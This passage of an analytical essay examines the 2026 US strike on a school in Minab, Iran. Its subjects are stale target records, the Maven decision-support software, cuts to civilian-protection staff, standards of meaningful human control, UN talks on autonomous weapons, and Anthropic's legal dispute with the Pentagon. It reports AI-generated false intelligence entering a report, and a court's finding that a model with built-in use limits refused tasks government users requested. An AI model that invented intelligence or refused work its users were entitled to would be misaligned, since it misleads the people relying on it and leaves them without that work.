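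Albergotti is right that the original error was human. Someone had correctly classified the building as part of a base, but nobody updated the entry when the building changed. However, "subtle" seems the wrong word for a new wall, separate entrances and a painted playground, and the later report of the 2019 note suggests that at least one analyst recognised them. The claim that AI would have done better is untested. According to his sources, reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have asked for software to compare new images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

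CNN's sources shift much of the responsibility to senior commanders, who they say knew that records were old and approved strikes anyway. This would be more serious than overlooking a change in a photograph. A commander who dismissed a specific warning about the Minab record would be closer to the recklessness that some international courts treat as criminal than one who never saw the warning. The published summaries describe warnings on "some" Iranian records and do not establish what was on the screen when someone approved the Minab strike.

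The officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave more weight to overreliance on Maven. That seems to conflict with CNN's account, because if the databases contained warnings about stale records, staff who expected such warnings were right. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the databases but not in Maven, or if commanders saw them and more junior staff did not. An investigator could settle this by reconstructing what each person's display showed before the strike.

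Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to expect more of a tool than the contract promises. Palantir's reply therefore covers its obligations but not how officers used the software. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, which suggests that the earlier version lacked at least part of this check. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies.

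These explanations concern different stages of the same strike, and each could be partly true. The old record caused the error, but a current photograph would have exposed it. If CNN's sources are right, whoever waived the second look bears most of the responsibility, because that look could have made up for both the bad record and the misplaced trust in Maven.

All three accounts warrant caution. Jack Shanahan, the expert Albergotti names, was the founding director of Project Maven, and Palantir has an obvious interest in blaming the data. Bloomberg's sources are officials who were directly involved in the investigation, so they are well informed, but readers cannot compare their version with the report.

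### What a crew over the school could have noticed

A fighter crew attacking the same coordinates with a camera pod in clear weather might have seen the wall, the pitch and the entrances onto the street. They might also have seen children if they had arrived before lessons or during a break. Any of these would have been reason enough to hold fire and ask a question, as the airman near Mosul did after seeing one unidentified person.

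The yard might have been empty during lessons, and a jet's cameras cannot see through a roof. The crew would not have known how old the record was or that an analyst had questioned it in 2019. Their orders would have described the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the gunship crew at Kunduz showed how easily people find details that fit a description they have been given. A crew carrying satellite-guided bombs on the first day of a war, with air defences still working, might not have looked at the building.

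A crew might therefore have caught the mistake, but a competent check of recent imagery beforehand would have been more reliable. Reviewers at headquarters could compare photographs from different years and search for the school's name without having to watch for missiles.

The people who launched the Tomahawks could do even less. Nobody would have known to redirect a missile in flight unless someone had reported in time that children were at the site.

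The time between the missile strikes affects whether the second could have been stopped, and accounts of it differ. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Scahill recounts a preschool teacher's description of two explosions in quick succession. A photograph caption in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* puts the strikes 40 minutes apart. If the teacher is right, nobody could have seen the effects of the first missile in time to stop the second. With 40 minutes between them, a drone or satellite image of the first impact might have shown children in time to divert or withhold the next missile. The witness account deserves more weight than an unexplained caption, but launch records would resolve the question.

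### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, a year after the Kabul drone strike. It set out 133 actions under 11 objectives. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan called for more thorough preparation for attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Regional commands received dedicated staff, some of whom acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence handled training and research.

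In early 2025 Hegseth asked commanders to choose among cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. According to ProPublica, nine chose the staff cut as the least damaging option, and the other two asked to keep everything. Current and former officials said Hegseth considered the work "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

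Counts of the cuts vary, partly because they cover different teams. The figures for the centre come from an unreleased Pentagon report described by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.

| Team | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Proposal of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time (ProPublica); fewer than 20 across several teams (Los Angeles Times) | 70 full-time staff |
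| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 | Would move from the Army to the Joint Staff |
| Central Command | 16 (ProPublica) or 10 (Los Angeles Times) | 1 | Regional commands could rebuild their teams |

Central Command had told Hegseth that the team needed at least nine people to function. It later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News. At half an hour per target, one adviser would need about 63 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, and ten advisers would need just over six. But even a larger staff would not have seen the school, because of the decision not to involve them in planning.

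The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of the programme on 13 May. By February 2025 the Pentagon had issued a department-wide policy, updated its targeting doctrine and mostly completed more than half of the 11 objectives. But it had not fully implemented any of them when the final deadline passed at the end of September 2025.

Some of the delay predated Hegseth. Components struggled to hire qualified people, and the programme's steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, when it last met. Although Hegseth had announced no formal decision on the proposals to cut the programme, it declined after February 2025 because staff left, the Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm, and a school that taught red-team methods lost contract money.

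The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not comply with its own policy on civilian casualties, which federal law requires it to have. Joint Staff and command officials warned that the cuts raised the risk of both failed strikes and civilian deaths. The evaluation ended before the war, so it cannot show that the cuts caused the Minab strike, but it does show that military officials had already warned about target misidentification.

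Pentagon officials only partly agreed. The under secretary for policy argued that the department had met two legal requirements by naming a senior official responsible for civilian casualties and keeping full-time staff at the centre. He saw no need for a compliance plan and wanted the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the senior official to oversee compliance, and left both recommendations unresolved. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation and affirmed the department's legal duties.

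Others thought the report too mild. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). Officials told Turse that the former chief's successors cannot investigate the Minab strike.

The centre has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that service members now use Maven and a second AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of a target. Using software could widen the search for schools and hospitals, but it could also remove an independent check if the software draws on the same records that put a site on the target list. An assessment based on the old Minab entry, for example, would have identified the site as a military compound.

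In April 2026 the under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, proposed a partial restoration with 70 full-time staff. Commanders supported it. Officials told ProPublica that moving the centre to the Joint Staff would give it more influence and make it easier to work with the Navy and Air Force. In his memo, Colby justified the number by the need to investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay people who had suffered it. All three tasks begin after a strike, so how much the restored teams could help prevent another Minab would depend on whether commanders let them review targets before launch.

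## How to judge whether human control was meaningful

A commander approved the strike that hit the Minab school, and a controller cleared the gunship at Kunduz to fire on a hospital. People formally made both decisions, but nobody has shown that any of them knew what building they were targeting. Asking only whether a human approved a strike isn't enough, because the answer is almost always yes. An investigator also needs a standard for what the approval should have involved.

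### Four standards

Article 36, the British group that published Holder's study of Uruzgan, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, calling for people to have such control over individual attacks. Its argument starts from two cases that nearly everyone rejects. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is happening. That person is present and active, so control must require more than presence.

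In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what else meaningful human control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the place where it will be used. A person must be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must answer for the outcome. Roff and Moyes gave no thresholds, so two reviewers can agree on these requirements and still disagree about whether 20 seconds was enough time to judge and intervene.

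Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft in the Netherlands, proposed a more exact account in 2018. They borrowed from a theory of free will, on which people control an action if whatever produces it responds to reasons. Their account has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. "System" here includes the staff and the organisation as well as the machine.
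- Tracing: it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and who can fairly be held responsible for its effects.

A reviewer can test tracking by asking whether the attack would have changed if one fact had been different. If an attack on a barracks would still have gone ahead had the building become a school, the attackers' reasons for sparing schools had no influence on it, however many officers approved it. The test is harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons matter or what counts as part of the system.

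American policy uses different words. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas points out that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. A flexible word may be justified, since a crew defending against incoming missiles cannot deliberate over each shot as a commander can over a strike on a house. But the requirement concerns what a weapon's design allows, so a force could meet it and still give an officer only 20 seconds to review a target. The directive also covers weapon systems, which makes it hard to apply to software such as Maven that recommends targets but does not release weapons.

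Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, because an officer who gives a weapon an area and a time limit is involved in the attack but may know nothing about the people it will hit. France's defence ethics committee took a stricter position in 2021. It rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, under conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions.

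The official wordings are useful for finding out whether a force broke its own rules. The tracking test and Article 36's demands for information and time are better for judging whether people controlled a particular strike, because a reviewer can compare them with what happened.

### Did the American directive change in 2026?

At a Senate hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon was asking for $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225 million the year before. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, she asked whether the rules were keeping up. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that the framework "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran.

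On 5 June President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by late November, so anyone reviewing a recent strike should check which version was in force on the day. For the Minab strike it was the 2023 version, which was still in effect afterwards, Lyngaas reported.

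The dispute over the directive extends to its basic terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the definitions over replacing them. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules on the subject (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

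In April, Pentagon officials approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. Although the revision is unclassified, the newest public edition dates from 2018.

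The change from initiating attacks to monitoring them would matter a great deal to a reviewer, because an overwhelmed officer who does nothing would then let an attack go ahead instead of preventing it. The doctrine presents this change as a possible future, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its present AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets".

### What the UN talks decided

States have been discussing an international standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. Participants did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons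 regulation* (2026).

The conference settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a measure. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a vote of a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough.

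Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

Even a binding treaty might not apply to most of the strikes that reviewers face, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, and an officer who approves a list from Maven does intervene, if only briefly. A treaty would cover that officer only if it also specified what approval must involve. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons are already subject to the law of war.

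### A pilot who knows only the coordinates

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of military targeting, thinks many participants in this debate look for control in the wrong place. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she compares the idea of meaningful human control with how armed forces already carry out air strikes.

A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may know little about what stands at the coordinates or why someone chose them, yet few people would say the strike was outside human control. Ekelhof concludes that control does not depend only on what the last person knows. Analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and commanders each exercise part of it, over hours or days. Many ordinary strikes would fail a rule that required full understanding in the cockpit. But requiring only that someone be in the cockpit would leave out the people who chose the target.

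Rejecting her starting point would mean holding that a strike by someone who cannot see the target never involves enough control. This would rule out most cruise missiles and many bombs, including strikes on remote air bases where the risk to civilians is small. Her account of how targeting works is more convincing than her argument that the process gives enough control.

The main reply to Ekelhof concerns responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find one who is responsible for it. For example, an analyst might vouch that an armed group owns a compound, a weapons specialist vouch for the blast radius, a lawyer confirm that a barracks is a lawful target, and a commander set its priority. All four could be right and the building could still be a school, if nobody had the job of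 checking that the record was current. It looks unfair to punish any of them, but if nobody is punished, there is still nobody responsible for checking the record. At Kunduz, too, each person relied on someone else to have identified the building.

The idea that human control can be spread across many decisions can also be applied too broadly. If a decision anywhere in the process counts as control, a manufacturer could argue that engineers controlled an attack through choices they made five years earlier.

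Ekelhof's description does not commit her to either result. Several people can already owe the same duty under the law, so dividing the work need not reduce anyone's blame. But divided control is adequate only if two conditions hold, both of which a reviewer can look for: a named person is accountable for each fact on which the attack depends, and whoever gives final approval can see which facts nobody has checked.

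### Six questions for a strike's record

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Someone reviewing a single strike needs questions they can answer from its logs, recordings and witness accounts.

1. What did the person who decided know? This means reconstructing what was on that person's screen and what others told them. If a database held a warning that the commander could not see, the fault may lie with whoever built or ran the system.
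2. How old was the information? Each fact needs its own date. A record may show yesterday's date because someone corrected a spelling, while the outline of the building is ten years old.
3. How long did the review take, and what did it consist of? Ten minutes spent confirming the wrong thing protects nobody.
4. Did anyone check an independent source? The source must have been able to contradict the identification. Two reports that draw on the same record count as one.
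5. Could the person refuse? Refusal takes authority, a working channel and enough time before the weapon is past recall. It helps to know whether anyone in that post had refused before, and what happened to them.
6. Did anyone override a warning? The record should show who did so and why. An override is not proof of fault, because some warnings are false alarms, but an override without a reason is hard to defend.

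The answers cannot be added up into a score, because an officer who cannot say no to an attack has no control over it, even with fresh data, plenty of time and three independent sources. The amount of time an officer needs, by contrast, depends on what the officer already knows and on whether the attack is called off when there is doubt.

Many records will have gaps. A reviewer should treat a missing answer as unknown, but if every gap counts as neutral, the forces that record least will look best. One way to avoid this is to count a gap against a force when its own rules required a record.

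The questions also matter for the legal test. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (not Geoffrey Corn, who proposed standards of proof for targeting), told Lyngaas that investigators of Minab would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and the output of any AI system involved. That depends largely on how old the information was, who had checked it and which warnings people had seen.

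### Two strikes compared

The table applies the questions to the aborted attack near Mosul and to the missile strike on Minab.

| Question | Near Mosul, 2017 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the decider know? | Someone had left a building, and the airman could not tell whether it was a civilian | Unpublished; the target list showed a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| How old was the information? | The sighting was seconds old; the age of the assessment behind the clearance is unknown | The outline of the base was about ten years out of date |
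| How long did the review take? | At most 20 seconds before release | Unknown for this target; the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours |
| Did anyone check an independent source? | Yes, the crew's own view | Civilian-protection staff did not review the site; it is unclear whether anyone compared recent images |
| Could the person refuse? | Yes, and he did | Commanders could have removed the target; the launch crews could not see it |
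| Did anyone override a warning? | No, a single doubt stopped the attack | CNN's sources say commanders overrode warnings about some Iranian records, but not whether this was one |

The airman had far less time than the planners of the Minab strike but more control over what happened, because he had a current view of the target and could stop the attack without first proving that he was right. A reviewer who recorded only the good outcome would miss that the checks before clearance had failed.

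The Minab strike fails the tracking test on the published facts. The building had become a school, but the attack went ahead as if it had not. An analyst inside the organisation had noticed the change in 2019, but this had no effect on the target list.

Tracing depends on who saw the warnings. If CNN's sources are right and a senior commander knowingly relied on old records, someone understood the risk and can answer for it, even though people failed to control the strike. If nobody with authority saw a warning, Minab looks more like the problem of many hands.

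The Minab strike may not have breached the wording of the American directive. A Tomahawk flies to a point that people choose, so its design let commanders exercise as much judgement as they liked.

### The Pentagon's answer

In spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to worries about AI by telling the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions". A Pentagon official said in a statement to CNN that responsibility for any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

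Hegseth's statement is right about responsibility, and this matters because it stops an officer from blaming the program. But it leaves open what the officer had to know or do, so it could be true of every strike in the Iran war, including the one on the school. The law does not settle that question in detail either. According to Lyngaas, it makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

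Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads U.S. Special Operations Command, can foresee AI determining which targets to hit, but said people must be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan US House body that can hold hearings but cannot pass laws, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and the Institute for Innovative Governance. Nobody on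 the list represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the hearing is useful for learning the objections but not for seeing how people who run these systems would answer them.

An inspector general with access to the logs could judge whether human control was meaningful. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, all Democrats, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to two cases. One was Minab, and the other was a military interdiction that forces aborted after false information, allegedly generated by AI, entered an intelligence report. Gulf News notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

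### The debate over decision support

Supporters of this software argue that it works faster than staff, searches more widely and overlooks fewer civilians. Opponents argue that nobody can properly verify its advice, that it increases the pressure to strike quickly and that it reduces legal judgement to arithmetic. There are serious counterarguments to each of these claims.

Supporters of decision-support software argue that it sorts the data in minutes and leaves people hours to think. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said that the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. His command later built a system that could attack "over a thousand targets every 24 hours". Critics reply that the saved time goes into attacking more targets. If one officer approved 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping, each would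 get about 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the work could spend about 14 minutes on each. Speed therefore helps civilians only if commanders add reviewers as the list grows, or shorten the list.

Software has the advantage of searching more widely than people can. No team of analysts can read everything an army collects, and a program might find a school's website that a tired analyst never looked for. But software searches only the data it can reach. Corn made this point about AI and added that people have the same limitation. Staff did not search the system that held the 2019 note about the Minab school. Connecting the systems would fix that problem, but once every tool and analyst draws on one store of data, a wrong entry can reach all of them, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

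Supporters of decision-support software have a better argument about missed civilians than critics sometimes admit. People misread the scene in Uruzgan and Kabul and fired on a hospital in Kunduz, and nobody has shown that a program's recommendation caused any of those mistakes. Software should be compared with real officers working at night with bad information, not with an ideal officer. But no armed force seems to have published figures showing that its software reduced civilian deaths, and Airwars' records from Somalia suggest the opposite, though looser rules may explain them. Total civilian deaths could also rise even if deaths per strike fell. If software halved civilian deaths from 0.4 to 0.2 per strike but helped commanders carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, the toll would rise from 40 to 60. Supporters might answer that more strikes end a war sooner, but they would need evidence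 for that.

Officers can check a program's target nomination without seeing how the program reached it, if the software shows them the image or report behind it. They already check informants' claims without being able to see how the informants think. Opponents say that officers can only trust a program whose reasoning they cannot see. This objection is weak for physical objects, because a photograph can show whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. It is much stronger when a program infers from someone's calls and movements that he belongs to an armed group. No photograph shows membership, so the officer may have nothing to check except the same pattern that the program used.

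Commanders set the pace, which in principle answers the objection about tempo. At Minab, for example, they could have struck only the targets that staff had time to verify. But the Pentagon itself expects, in its revised doctrine, that AI will "increase the tempo of operations", and commanders have a reason to keep up with an opponent who uses similar tools. The strength of that reason depends on the mission. Michael gave senators the example of a space-based interceptor that might have 90 seconds to hit a hypersonic missile after launch, which leaves almost no time for human review. When the target is a naval base that has stood in the same place for decades, commanders have time to get another photograph.

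Lawyers worry about turning judgement into numbers because no formula can determine how many lives a command post is worth. Armed forces used numbers such as collateral damage estimates and casualty cutoff values long before they used AI, but a cutoff passes a hard case to another person. When software ranks cases by subtracting expected civilian deaths from military value, it makes the comparison before anyone reads the ranking, and the cases at the bottom may never reach a person. Experts told Lyngaas that people should never hand this weighing to a machine. A sensible boundary would let software estimate how many people are in a building, which someone can test afterwards, but leave a commander to decide whether the attack is worth the risk to them.

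Tempo is the hardest of the three objections for supporters to answer, because it undermines their best argument. Most of the other benefits, such as reading the source reports or questioning a ranking, depend on people having time.

### Anthropic and the limits on use

A separate dispute concerns who may restrict how the military uses AI. According to Lyngaas's sources, American forces used Anthropic's model Claude to sift data and flag possible targets in Iran. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

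Hegseth based the supply chain risk designation of March 2026 on two laws. AP describes such designations as protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other two to one (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

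The DC Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger operations. The company could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority noted that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

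Both sides appeal to predictability, which is also Article 36's first requirement for a weapon. The Pentagon fears that a model will unexpectedly refuse. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so it fears that a model will attack the wrong target. Which error is worse depends on the task. If a missile is about to hit a ship, a refusal can get the crew killed, while in a planned strike on a building it usually causes a delay.

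The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. That argument is weaker when the government's rules are vague. The limits set by "all lawful uses" depend on law that does not specify how much a commander must check, and on a directive that the Pentagon is rewriting.

NSPM-11 made the government's position general policy. According to Mondaq, it directs agencies to write contracts that prevent any company from blocking or disabling an AI system, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

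The dispute over Anthropic's limits matters less to reviews of air strikes than its publicity suggests. Neither limit would have prevented the Minab strike, because an officer approved the target, so the attack was not fully autonomous. The company's objections did not rule out using Claude to help find targets that people then approved. A reviewer should still ask whether a model declined or shortened any task before a strike, since an officer could mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

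In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
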